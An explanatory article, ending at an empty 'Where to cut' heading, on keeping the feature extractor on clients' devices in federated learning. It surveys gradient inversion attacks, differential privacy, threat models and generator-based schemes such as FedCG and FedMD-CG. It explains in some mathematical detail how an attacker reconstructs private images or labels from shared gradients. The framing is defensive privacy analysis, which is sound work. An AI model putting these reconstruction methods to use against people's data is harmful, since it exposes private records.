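# Keeping the feature extractor on the device in federated learning: what it protects and what still leaks

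## How federated learning shares a model, and why the shared part can leak

Federated learning trains one neural network on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner (a client) trains a copy of the network on its own records and sends the trained copy to a central server, which merges the copies and sends the merged network back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the training data would be photographs and everything people type, including passwords.

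The records stay on the client's device, but each client computes its upload from them, so the upload can reveal some of them. McMahan and colleagues noted that in a simple text model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an upload can show exactly which words the user typed. They expected large image networks to be harder to attack, but not safe. Since 2019, other researchers have reconstructed training photographs from uploads. One proposed remedy is to keep the first layers of the network on the client's device and upload only the rest. Whether that helps depends on what is sent during a round of training and how an attacker could use it to recover the data.

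### One round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights, the adjustable numbers that fix what the network computes. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and runs ordinary gradient descent on them, for one pass through the data or several. It sends back its new weights w_k. The server then takes an average in which a client with n_k of the n training examples gets a share of n_k/n:

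w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

The next round begins from w_new. If each client takes only one step before reporting, the method is called federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD). Sending the gradient or the new weights then makes no difference to privacy, because the server has the weights it sent out and the step size. It can subtract the new weights from the old ones and divide by the step size to get the gradient. After several local steps, the change in weights combines several gradients, which are harder to separate.

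Averaging the weights of separately trained networks works better when they start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers from different random starting points and averaged them, the result performed badly. When both started from the same point, the average did better than either network on the full training set. Federated averaging gets this benefit because every client starts each round from the same weights. A scheme with private extractors loses part of this benefit because the heads still start out equal, but each one sits on a different extractor.

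Clients' data usually differ as well. One phone owner's photographs, for example, are not a random sample of everyone's. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, and non-IID when clients draw from different distributions. One clinic may see mostly healthy patients and another mostly sick ones (label skew), or two clinics may photograph the same conditions with different cameras (domain shift).

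### The extractor and the head

One of the test networks in the 2016 paper takes as input a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, turn the 784 pixels into 3,136 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, reduces those to 512, and a last layer turns the 512 into ten class scores. The network has 1,663,370 weights.

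The feature extractor is the first part of such a network, up to some chosen cut, and its output for one image is that image's features. The classifier head is everything after the cut. If the designer cuts just before the last layer, the features are 512 numbers and the head has 5,130 weights, or 0.3 percent of the network. If the cut comes after the convolutions, the head has about 97 percent of the weights and the features outnumber the pixels four to one. "Only the head leaves the device" describes both designs, so it means little unless the reader knows where the cut is. *FedCG* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), which keeps the extractor private, cuts a similar small network after the convolutions, keeping two convolutional layers on the device and sharing three fully connected layers.

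### How an attacker works back from a gradient

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the gradient depends on the training example as well as the weights, sharing it can leak information about the example.

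The simplest example of this leak is a single neuron in a fully connected layer, which computes z = w·x + b from its input x. If c is the slope of the loss with respect to z, then by the chain rule the slope is c·x_i for each weight w_i and c for the bias b. Dividing a weight's slope by the bias's slope gives x_i exactly, and doing so for every weight gives the whole input. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that an attacker can recover a single input to a fully connected layer this way wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as the slopes are not all zero. With a batch of several examples, the division gives a weighted mixture of their inputs, unless only one example activated the neuron.

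Convolutional layers do not generally allow this shortcut, so the attacker has to search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, published the search that most later work builds on. The attacker knows the network F, its weights W and the client's gradient ∇W. They start with random noise as a dummy image x′ and a random dummy label y′, feed these through the network, and compute the gradient ∇W′ that a client holding them would have sent. The squared distance between the two gradients is the quantity to shrink:

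D(x′, y′) = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², where ∇W′ = ∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′) / ∂W

Here ℓ is the training loss. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights, the attack holds W fixed and repeatedly adjusts x′ and y′ to reduce D. If the search succeeds, the dummy image turns into the client's image as the gradients come to match.

Zhu and colleagues recovered images from four standard collections with a mean squared pixel error below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also recovered most of the wording of sentences from a language model. Their test conditions favored the attacker. D already contains a gradient, so minimizing it by gradient descent requires second derivatives. To make the network smooth enough for this, they replaced its usual ReLU activations (which pass positive values and zero out the rest) with sigmoids. They also used random, untrained weights. Zhao, Mopuri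 and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, soon removed one difficulty for the attacker by extracting the true label directly from the gradient.

Most studies of reconstructed images report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 24 dB means an MSE of about 0.004, or a typical pixel error of about 0.06. Each additional 6 dB halves that error.

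By this measure, the 2019 search worked poorly on realistic networks. Geiping and colleagues ran it on 100 small photographs and got an average of 46.25 dB from a shallow untrained network but only 6.90 dB from a trained ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier. They changed the search to penalise speckled images and to compare only the directions of the two gradients (one minus their cosine similarity), since a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has got. This raised the trained ResNet's score to 13.95 dB. That is still low, with a typical pixel error of about 0.2, but the images were recognisable and looked better than reconstructions from an untrained ResNet that scored 19.83 dB. PSNR is therefore worth reading alongside the images.

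The improved attack also recovered full-size photographs from a trained 152-layer network. Two pictures of tench came out clearly, but almost nothing of a black swan was visible. The attack still recovered several recognisable images from a gradient averaged over 100 small ones. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, then pointed out that the attacker in these tests knew the labels and the batch's averages and variances from the normalisation layers, none of which clients need to reveal. When they withheld the averages and variances, the attack no longer produced a recognisable full-size photograph.

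How much these attacks can recover today depends on the network and on what the server is allowed to do. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. They judge that image reconstruction by search "appears improbable" in modern, well-tuned vision systems, even from a single image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100 percent of batches of up to 128 photographs from one round with the same kind of server. They used the division described above, then subtracted each recovered image from the gradient to isolate more images. The two results are compatible because the division attack needs a fully connected first layer,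 which image classifiers rarely have, and Valadi and colleagues excluded such closed-form attacks from their study. They also excluded attackers who have learned what typical client data look like.

Gradients can expose text too. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt private passages from the gradients of modern language models, even after adding some noise. A malicious server, which also alters the weights it sends out, can recover more. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier attack of this kind that recovered up to 1,024 photographs per batch over ten rounds.

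### Noise and encryption

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence what a procedure releases. Take two datasets that differ in a single record and any set S of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(output in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, second dataset) + δ

for every such pair and every S. With small ε and δ, an observer can hardly tell whether the record was there. In training, engineers usually get the guarantee by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The noise costs accuracy. In an early test by Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 73.3 percent and failed to stop their attack, while a variance of 0.01 stopped it and left accuracy at 45.3 percent. That test measured noise as an obstacle to one attack, which is a weaker thing than a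 guarantee.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' uploads without seeing any individual upload. It hides who contributed what, but Huang and colleagues note that the server can still run gradient inversion on the sum, much as it would on one large batch.

Wu and colleagues argue for private extractors because adding noise lowers accuracy, and the heavier kinds of encryption multiply the computing and communication that a large network needs. Keeping some layers on the device does neither, at least directly.

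### Why hiding the first layers should help

Write E for the extractor, so that an image x has features h = E(x). Suppose the server has only the head and the head's gradient. It can still measure how far a dummy gradient is from the real one. To improve the dummy image, though, it needs the slope of that distance D with respect to each pixel, and the chain rule splits this slope in two:

∂D/∂x′ = (∂h′/∂x′)ᵀ · ∂D/∂h′

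The server can compute the second factor from the head. The first factor is the derivative of the extractor, which the server can't compute without the extractor's weights. The search can therefore move towards the right features, but it can't work back from them to the pixels. The division attack can't recover the pixels either, because the client never sends the first layer's gradient. If the head begins with a fully connected layer, division recovers only the features.

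A single gradient of the head can reveal at most the batch's features and labels. For given head weights, the gradient depends only on these, so two images with the same features and the same label produce exactly the same gradient. Geiping and colleagues observe that recovering an input from a full gradient is strictly easier than recovering it from the features of the last convolutional layer, and that features often lead back only to a similar image with the right layout and dominant colours. Keeping the extractor private should leave the attacker with the harder problem of recovering the input from its features, without the network needed to solve it. The limit is looser over many rounds, because the extractor keeps changing and the server receives gradients computed from the same records with several versions of it.

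This assumes that the attacker has no good replacement for the extractor. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, the attacker uses a randomly initialised network, which is close to the weakest choice available. An attacker with images similar to the client's could train a substitute, and the more closely it matched the client's extractor, the less protection keeping the extractor on the device would provide.

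### Four ways to divide the network

Researchers have chosen to share either the extractor or the head, mostly for reasons other than secrecy. Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*, and Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, upload the extractor and give each client its own head. Collins and colleagues reason that clients can often use the same features even where their labels differ. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Think Locally, Act Globally*, instead keep a separate extractor on each device and share the head, which saves bandwidth and suits devices with unusual data.

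Liang and colleagues did not aim to keep the extractor secret. In their algorithm, the server sets the extractors' starting weights, and to classify an input from a new device, they run it through every client's extractor and combine the answers. Wu and colleagues, who did design for privacy, add a generator. This network takes noise and a class label and produces artificial features resembling the extractor's, so that clients can learn from one another's features without exchanging extractors.

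| Arrangement | Uploaded | Kept on the device | Example | What a server attempting inversion lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | Extractor and head | Data only | McMahan and colleagues | No part of the network |
| Share only the extractor (reverse split) | Extractor | Head | Arivazhagan and colleagues; Collins and colleagues | The head |
| Share only the head (local-extractor split) | Head | Extractor | Liang and colleagues | The extractor and its gradient |
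| Share the head and a generator | Head and generator | Extractor | Wu and colleagues | The extractor and its gradient, though the generator imitates its features |

The reverse split keeps the head on the device but uploads the layers that touch the raw data, so keeping part of the model local does not by itself make it a privacy measure. If the first uploaded layer is fully connected, an attacker can recover any isolated input by division, without the head. An attacker using gradient matching would have to guess the head, but in the digit classifier the head could have as few as 5,130 weights.

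The generator also leaks some information. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, the attacker adjusts a dummy image to bring the averages and variances of its features closer to those of the generator's output. Other things being equal, a server that receives the head and the generator has at least as much information as one that receives only the head, so only a gain in accuracy can justify uploading the generator.

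## Decide who the adversary is and what stays secret from them

Keeping the feature extractor on the device stops only some attackers, and labels like "malicious" and "honest-but-curious" aren't enough to tell which. Wu and colleagues call their server malicious, although it only studies what it receives. The server in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) counts as honest-but-curious, yet it chooses the network's architecture in advance, including components that make the clients' data easier to recover. Diana and colleagues assume a malicious server that may change the weights but not the architecture, so in that respect it can do less than the honest-but-curious one. A useful threat model specifies what the attacker receives, can change, already knows and wants. It should come before the design, because it affects where to split the network and what else clients can safely upload.

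### Who might attack, and what they receive

The server receives every upload. In the scheme by Wu and colleagues, this includes each client's head and generator in every round, plus the size of the client's dataset, which the server uses to weight the average. An honest-but-curious server can keep all of this and study how one client's head changes over time. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), guidance from a UK government unit, lists "observing model changes over time" as a separate risk from observing a single client's update.

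A malicious server also chooses what to send back. Diana and colleagues assume that clients install the weights they receive without checking them, while Valadi and colleagues point to evidence that clients can detect tampering by inspecting the model or the gradients. A shared generator gives such a server an extra way in. Each client in Wu and colleagues' scheme trains its extractor E by minimising

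classification loss + γ · ‖E(x) − G(z, y)‖²

Here G(z, y) is the artificial feature vector that the global generator produces from noise z and label y, and γ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The extractor therefore learns to imitate the generator, which the server supplies. A malicious server could send a generator designed to steer the hidden extractor towards features that are easy to invert, without seeing the extractor's weights. Wu and colleagues' privacy analysis does not cover this attack. *LightSplit* (2026) describes a similar attack on split learning, a related method in which clients send the server the features of every example and get gradients back. The server manipulates those gradients to take control of the client's extractor.

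Another client sees less of any one participant than the server does, because it receives only the merged head and generator. But it has a complete working network for the same task, which the server lacks. Wilson, in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, showed that an honest-but-curious client can attack its peers in ordinary federated learning. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) shows that a malicious client in split learning can recover approximations of other clients' training examples. Neither paper's setup is the local-extractor split, but both results are reason enough to include clients among the possible adversaries.

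An eavesdropper on a client's unencrypted link sees everything the client sends and receives. Encrypting the link largely prevents this, but it doesn't stop break-ins. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns that attackers may also reach models on the devices or at their destination. Someone who breaks into a client's device gets both the data and the extractor, so hiding the extractor from the server doesn't protect against this attacker.

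Anyone who receives the trained model is also a possible adversary. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which the RTAU published under its former name, CDEI, separates attacks on the updates from attacks on the finished model. Defences that protect the updates can fail to protect the finished model, because the network may have memorised some of its training data.

### What they might want

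An attacker may want the inputs, such as a patient's X-ray. Features matter mostly because they may help an attacker reconstruct the input. Labels can be as sensitive as inputs, because in a medical dataset the label is often the diagnosis.

A scheme can protect the inputs and still give away labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Consistency via Knowledge Distillation Using Conditional Generator*, also share a head and a generator. They argue that the generator imitates only abstract features, and that different inputs can produce the same activations in the top layers, which makes reconstruction hard. That argument is about inputs. When their server combines the clients' models, it weights client i on class y by

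n_i^y / Σ_j n_j^y

where n_i^y is the number of examples of class y that client i holds. To compute this, the server has to know how many cases of each class every client has. If one hospital reports a single case of a rare disease, the server learns that without attacking anything. Wu and colleagues' server draws labels uniformly and needs only the total size of each dataset.

Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which is revealing if everyone in the data has the same illness. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes attribute inference (learning something sensitive about one record) from property inference (learning something about the dataset as a whole). This distinction can disappear when a client trains on very little data. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), each client fine-tunes a speech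 model on a single utterance. The server never receives the recording, but it infers the speaker's attributes by comparing the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It does this with a classifier that it trained by fine-tuning models on public recordings from speakers with known attributes.

### Exposed and secret layers

*Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to work out which of these aims a design blocks. It divides the layers into an exposed set and a secret set. The attacker knows everything about the exposed layers and has none of the secret layers' weights, so it can compute only what the exposed weights allow. Mazzone and colleagues encrypt the secret layers, but the same reasoning works when those layers stay on the device. Under the local-extractor split, the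 extractor is the secret set and the head is the exposed set.

Mazzone and colleagues consider three attacks that reconstruct inputs, all of which need the first layer. One adjusts a dummy image until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class, which gives a typical member of the class rather than a real record. Another trains an image generator against the network for the same purpose. The third is gradient matching, which, as explained earlier, can't recover the pixels without the derivative of the layers kept secret from the adversary. The other two need that derivative as well. Mazzone and colleagues concluded that hiding the first layer stops these three attacks, but they ran no experiment to check. They didn't claim that it stops reconstruction in general, because other attacks might work without the first layer.

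Membership inference relies more on the last layers. Early layers tend to learn general patterns such as edges, while later ones specialise and are more likely to memorise individual examples. In Mazzone and colleagues' tests, the last layer leaked the most, and that is the layer a client uploads when it shares only the head. But their attack begins by running the candidate record through the network, which a server without the extractor can't do. Mazzone and colleagues consider the attack impossible for an adversary with this limitation. To exploit the uploaded head, an attacker would still need the record's features, which a substitute extractor or another client's extractor might provide.

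For personal attributes, they found no layer that was consistently safer than the others. To recover labels and features, an attacker needs only the head's gradients, because the last layer's gradient can reveal the label and the first layer's gradient can reveal the features. Mazzone and colleagues found the same problem when they encrypted a single middle layer, because an attacker could still calculate its output from the gradient of the next exposed layer.

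| Aim | What the attack uses | If the extractor is secret | If the attacker has a good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The first layer | These attacks stop at the features | Can continue towards the input |
| Features | The head's first layer | Still at risk | Still at risk |
| Labels | The last layer | Still at risk | Still at risk |
| Membership | Mainly the last layer, plus the candidate record's features | Blocked in this form | Possible |
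| Personal attributes | No consistent layer | Harder, since the attacker can't run its own examples through the network | Possible |

In Mazzone and colleagues' scheme, the parties decrypt some results together during training, and a malicious party can abuse that step to read any layer. Their findings about malicious attackers don't apply to a local extractor, which never leaves the device, even in encrypted form. A malicious server therefore has to influence the extractor through the head and generator it sends.

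### Local does not mean secret

An extractor is local if its weights never leave the device, and secret if the attacker can't get it, or something that behaves like it, some other way. The table's third column assumes the extractor is secret, but the local-extractor split by itself guarantees only that it is local.

The clearest example is a client that downloads a public pretrained model, freezes it and trains only a head on its features. The client never uploads the extractor, but anyone can download the same one. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes an attack on this arrangement that reconstructs the feature vectors of training images from the trained head, then inverts the public model to turn those vectors into images.

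Privately fine-tuning the public model may add little protection. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changes a language model's weights so little that a server can still predict the private labels accurately with its own pretrained copy. That server receives features directly, which makes the prediction easier than under the local-extractor split.

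The server can also know the starting weights of each client's private extractor, because it usually sends every client an initial model, which may include the extractor. Clients can avoid this by drawing their own random starting weights, but averaging their heads then helps less.

Hiding the architecture is harder, since the server usually prescribes it, and probably less valuable. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists a known client architecture among the things that make attacks stronger. But attackers can often substitute one kind of knowledge for another. *LightSplit* describes one attack, UnSplit, that needs the architecture but no extra data. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents another that needs neither the extractor's architecture nor its weights, but uses public data to help train a substitute extractor. Shabbir and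 colleagues note that this extra data only needs a distribution similar to that of the client's data. These attacks start from the features of individual examples. Under the local-extractor split, a server would first have to recover those features from the head's upload.

A colluding client can supply both similar data and a trained extractor. *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing to Enhance Client-side Data Privacy* (2022) describes such an attack in split learning. The dishonest client trains a decoder to reconstruct its own records from the features its extractor produces, then applies the decoder to features the server has received from other clients. How well the decoder works on another client's features depends on how alike the two extractors are. Sharing a generator helps clients learn from one another, but it may also help a dishonest client carry out this attack. Every client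 trains its extractor to imitate the same generator, which probably makes the extractors more alike.

An attacker with enough input-output pairs can recover a simple extractor exactly. Mazzone and colleagues point out that a single layer computing y = wx + b gives a system of linear equations in w and b. For a 784-pixel image, each output has 784 weights and one bias, so 785 independent pairs are enough. Two layers with a non-linear function between them are much harder to solve, though an attacker may need only an approximation.

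Researchers have argued over how much an attacker with matching pairs matters. *NeuraCrypt* (2021) proposes that each hospital encode its X-rays with its own secret, random neural network and publish the encoded versions. Its developers said that their tests did not prove the scheme private, and invited others to attack it. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021) attacks the scheme and includes a reply from the developers. They object that this attacker already has all the original images and so has no reason to attack, and that their main challenge remains unsolved. The first objection is weaker for an attacker who has only some of the originals, which could be enough to learn about the encoder and then go after the rest. A hospital in a federation is in a similar position, because it has its own X-rays and wants to know about other hospitals' X-rays.

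### A threat statement for four hospitals

Suppose four hospitals train a shared classifier for chest X-rays, and an outside company runs the server. Their threat statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Uploads | Each hospital sends its head, its generator and its number of training images in every round. It does not send class counts. |
| Extractor | Each hospital draws its own random starting weights. Everyone knows the architecture. |
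| Attackers in scope | The server; any one hospital; the server and one hospital together. All follow the protocol. |
| What they have | The server has every upload from every round. A hospital has its own X-rays, its trained extractor and every merged head and generator. All of them have public chest X-rays. |
| What must stay private | The X-rays, whether a given patient was in the training data, and personal attributes such as age or sex. |
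| What attackers may learn | Dataset sizes, features and the mix of diagnoses, provided that none of these leads back to a patient. |
| Out of scope | A malicious server; two or more hospitals colluding; break-ins; eavesdroppers on encrypted links; sabotage of the model; release of the finished network outside the group. |

The statement assumes public X-rays because collections of them exist, including the two benchmark collections on which NeuraCrypt's developers tested it. It includes collusion because one dishonest hospital would give the server a trained extractor, and random starting weights don't prevent that. "Follow the protocol" also needs a definition. Mazzone and colleagues note that a participant can carry out every step correctly and still train on inputs crafted for an attack. The hospitals should decide whether that counts as following the protocol, and the cautious choice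 is to count it.

The limit of one dishonest hospital matters because there are only four. If the server only averaged the uploads, a hospital that knew the dataset sizes could subtract its own share and get the average of the other three. Three hospitals working together could work out the fourth's upload. Wu and colleagues' server trains the averaged head and generator further before sending them out, so the subtraction would be only approximate.

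Leaving a malicious server out of the threat model needs more justification than any other choice, because the server can influence every extractor through the generator. A contract with regular audits might be enough. If the hospitals don't trust the company enough to rely on that, they should include a malicious server, and they may have to give up the generator. Releasing the finished network needs a separate assessment. If a hospital gives its complete classifier to a software supplier, the supplier also gets the extractor and can run the attacks that need the first layer.

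## Choose the cut and train the parts that are uploaded

When the extractor stays on the device, a client can learn from other clients only through what the server sends back. In the simplest scheme, the server sends back a head. Other schemes add a generator.

### Sharing only the head

Liang and colleagues call their head-sharing algorithm LG-FedAvg (local-global federated averaging). In each round the server sends the current head to some of the clients. Each client attaches this head to its own extractor and trains both on its own data, with the usual classification loss:

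L = CE(C(E(x)), y)

Here E is the extractor, C is the head, and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The client uploads the new head and keeps the extractor for its next round. The server averages the heads, weighting each by its client's dataset size, as in FedAvg.

It isn't obvious that averaging the clients' heads should work, because each weight in a head multiplies one particular feature. If feature 12 responds to stripes at one client and to corners at another, the average of their two weights suits neither. Liang and colleagues argue that the shared head aligns the features indirectly, because an extractor whose features don't fit the head has a high loss. This effect is probably weaker when clients train for a long time between rounds, since each client also adapts its copy of the head to its own extractor.

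FedSplit, a baseline in the tests by Wu and colleagues, also shares only the head and is in practice the same procedure. They attribute its lower accuracy to the private extractors taking no part in the federation.

LG-FedAvg's published experiments are a poor template for a privacy scheme. Liang and colleagues first trained the whole network with ordinary FedAvg until it reached a target accuracy. In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used 1,200 rounds of full sharing before 100 rounds of split training. For CIFAR-10 they also reversed the split to save bandwidth, sharing the two convolutional layers, which had 2,872 of the network's 64,102 weights, and keeping the rest local. To classify images from unknown devices, the clients sent their local layers to the server once for averaging. A scheme meant to protect inputs can do none of these things, so the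 CIFAR-10 accuracies don't apply to it. The test on handwritten digits did share the last two layers, but it also began with full sharing.

### Adding a generator: FedCG

FedCG, the scheme by Wu and colleagues, gives the clients a shared generator as well as a shared head. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), in which a generator G trains against a discriminator Q. Q takes a feature vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for real features and low for artificial ones. Both the discriminator and the extractor stay on the device.

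**Training the extractor and head.** The client replaces its head with the global one and holds the global generator G_g fixed. It then minimises the loss given earlier, the classification loss plus γ · ‖E(x) − G_g(z, y)‖². The weight γ starts at 0 because the generator is poor early in training.

The second term does less than it seems to. Let m_y be the generator's average output for class y. Averaged over the noise, the squared distance equals

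‖E(x) − m_y‖² + (the variance of the generator's output for class y)

The extractor can't affect the variance, so on average the term pulls every image of class y towards the single point m_y. The server could get much the same effect by sending one vector per class. *Choice Outweighs Effort* (2025) describes a scheme that works roughly this way, with a loss that draws features towards class averages shared by all clients. But its clients also upload their extractors in selected rounds, so it is not a local-extractor split.

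**Training the generator.** Next the client freezes its extractor and copies the global generator's weights into its own generator. For each batch it computes real features E(x) and artificial features G(z, y) with the same labels, then alternately minimises two losses:

L_disc = log(1 − Q(E(x))) + log Q(G(z, y))

L_gen = log(1 − Q(G(z, y)))

Lowering L_disc trains the discriminator to distinguish the two kinds of feature, while lowering L_gen trains the generator to produce output that the discriminator scores as real. Wu and colleagues also add a diversity loss to make the generator more stable.

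As printed, L_disc has no lower bound, and its gradient is largest on examples that the discriminator already classifies correctly. The usual form, −log Q(E(x)) − log(1 − Q(G(z, y))), has the same aim and avoids both problems. Unlike in a typical conditional GAN, the discriminator receives only the features and not the label, so neither loss penalises a realistic feature vector of the wrong class.

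**Merging on the server.** The server averages the generators and the heads, weighted by dataset size. It then refines the result by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of others. It draws noise z and a label y, with every class equally likely, and computes two sets of class probabilities:

P_clients = softmax( Σ (n_i / n) · C_i(G_i(z, y)) )

P_global = softmax( C_g(G_g(z, y)) )

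Softmax turns class scores into probabilities. The server adjusts the global generator and head to bring the two probability distributions closer together, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It needs no real images for this, not even public ones. In the experiments, each client made 20 passes through its data per round, the server took 2,000 distillation steps, and training lasted 100 rounds.

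When training ends, each client has a personal classifier made of its own extractor and a head that started each round as a copy of the global head.

### When the generator and the head do not match: FedMD-CG

FedCG's distillation works only if each client's head can classify the features from that client's generator, because otherwise P_clients is a poor target for the global networks. Luo and colleagues argue that the heads fail to do this in practice. They found that the loss of each client's head on its own generator's output stayed higher in FedCG than in their scheme and didn't converge. When they replaced the distillation with plain averaging, FedCG's accuracy on the clients' own CIFAR-10 test images rose from 30.4 to 41.9 percent, but the change made almost no difference on handwritten characters.

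The missing label in the discriminator could be one cause. But Luo and colleagues tested their own version of FedCG, which used a different generator and far less local training per round. In the original tests, FedCG was more accurate than FedSplit in all six settings. Mismatch is best treated as a risk to monitor, which each client can do by computing its head's loss on generated features every round.

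Their own scheme, FedMD-CG, has no discriminator. The client trains its extractor and head with four terms (softmax is left out here for readability):

L = CE(C(E(x)), y) + λ₁ · CE(C(G_g(z, ŷ)), ŷ) + λ₂ · ‖E(x) − G_g(z, y)‖² + λ₃ · KL(C(E(x)) ‖ C(G_g(z, y)))

The λ₂ term comes from FedCG. The λ₃ term also brings the class probabilities for real and generated features closer together. The λ₁ term trains the head on generated features whose labels ŷ follow the class proportions of all clients combined, so the head is trained on classes that are rare or missing in the client's own data. For this term, the variety of the generator's output does matter. All three weights start at 0 and rise during training.

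The client then trains its generator against the finished extractor and head:

L_G = KL(C(G(z, y)) ‖ C(E(x))) + λ₄ · ‖G(z, y) − E(x)‖² + λ₅ · CE(C(G(z, y)), y) + λ₆ · L_div

The λ₅ term deals with the mismatch directly, because it penalises any generated feature vector that the head assigns to the wrong class. The λ₄ term has a side effect. Noise and images are paired at random, so the output that minimises this term is the average of the client's real features for class y, whatever the noise. The diversity term works against that collapse:

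L_div = exp( −(1/B²) · Σ ‖f_j − f_k‖ · ‖z_j − z_k‖ · exp(‖y_j − y_k‖₁) )

The sum runs over all pairs in a batch of B generated feature vectors f, with noise z and labels y. Each label is a list of zeros with a 1 at the position of its class, so two different labels are a distance of 2 apart. A pair from different classes so gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a pair from the same class, which strongly pushes the generator to keep the classes apart during training.

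The λ₄ term also affects privacy. If a client has only one image of some class, the class average is that image's feature vector. The client then trains its generator to output something close to this vector, and uploads the generator.

On the server, FedMD-CG averages the generators and heads and then distils in a "crossed" manner. It takes the probabilities from each client's own pair, C_i(G_i(z, ŷ)), as the target for three other combinations:

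- the global head on the global generator's features
- the global head on the client generator's features
- the client's head on the global generator's features

This is meant to make the global head work with every client's features and the global generator work with every client's head. The four hospitals in the threat statement couldn't use FedMD-CG as published, because its server needs class counts. They could weight by dataset size and draw labels uniformly, as FedCG does, but Luo and colleagues did not test that variant.

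The generator also slows training. Luo and colleagues report that a round of FedMD-CG took two to three times as long as a round of FedAvg or LG-FedAvg. A badly trained generator can be worse than none. On CIFAR-10 with fairly similar clients, FedMD-CG reached 54.8 percent accuracy on the clients' own test images, compared with 50.1 percent for LG-FedAvg. When the researchers removed every term except the KL term from the generator's loss, FedMD-CG's accuracy fell to 44.3 percent.

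### Other ways to train a generator

Wang, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FedFG*, keep FedCG's division of the network but train the generator by flow matching, which needs no discriminator. The client takes a noise vector h₀, a real feature vector h₁ and a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

h_t = t · h₁ + (1 − t) · h₀

(with the option of a little extra noise). It trains a network v to predict the direction from noise to feature by minimising

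‖v(h_t, t, y) − (h₁ − h₀)‖²

To generate a feature vector, the generator starts from new noise and follows v from t = 0 to t = 1. Unlike FedCG's losses, its loss penalises features of the wrong class, because v takes the label y as an input and y is always the label of the real feature h₁.

FedFG trains the extractor with the classification loss alone. The global generator never acts on the extractor, so a malicious server cannot use the generator to steer it, although the server still supplies the head. The drawback is that only the shared head aligns the clients' features.

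The server also uses the generator to screen uploads, as a defence against clients who sabotage the model. It runs artificial features through every client's head and discards heads that get too many wrong or whose outputs differ too much from the rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still use the generator to guide gradient inversion, and that training the generator and screening uploads add computing and communication.

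| Scheme | Uploaded in each round | What trains the extractor | What trains the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG-FedAvg, FedSplit | Head | Classification loss | No generator |
| FedCG | Head, generator, dataset size | Classification loss and distance to generated features | A discriminator |
| FedMD-CG | Head, generator, class counts | Classification loss, distance to generated features and agreement on class probabilities | Distance to real features, the client's head and a diversity term |
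| FedFG | Head, generator | Classification loss | Flow matching on real features |

The server can also train the generator itself. In FedGen, another baseline in the tests by Wu and colleagues, clients share only their heads and the server distils a generator from them. *Generated Preserved Adversarial Federated Learning for Enhanced Image Analysis* (Lakrouni, Bah and Sebgui, 2025) also trains the generator on the server, using the clients' feedback, and applies the method to medical images. With either method, no client uploads a generator fitted to its own features, but FedGen shows that a server can build a feature generator from the heads alone. The heads recognise the features this generator produces, though they may not look much like the clients' real ones.

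Clients that share a generator don't necessarily keep their extractor private. In one version of *GeFL* (2024), clients first train a common extractor together and share it, then train generators to imitate its features.

### Where to cut

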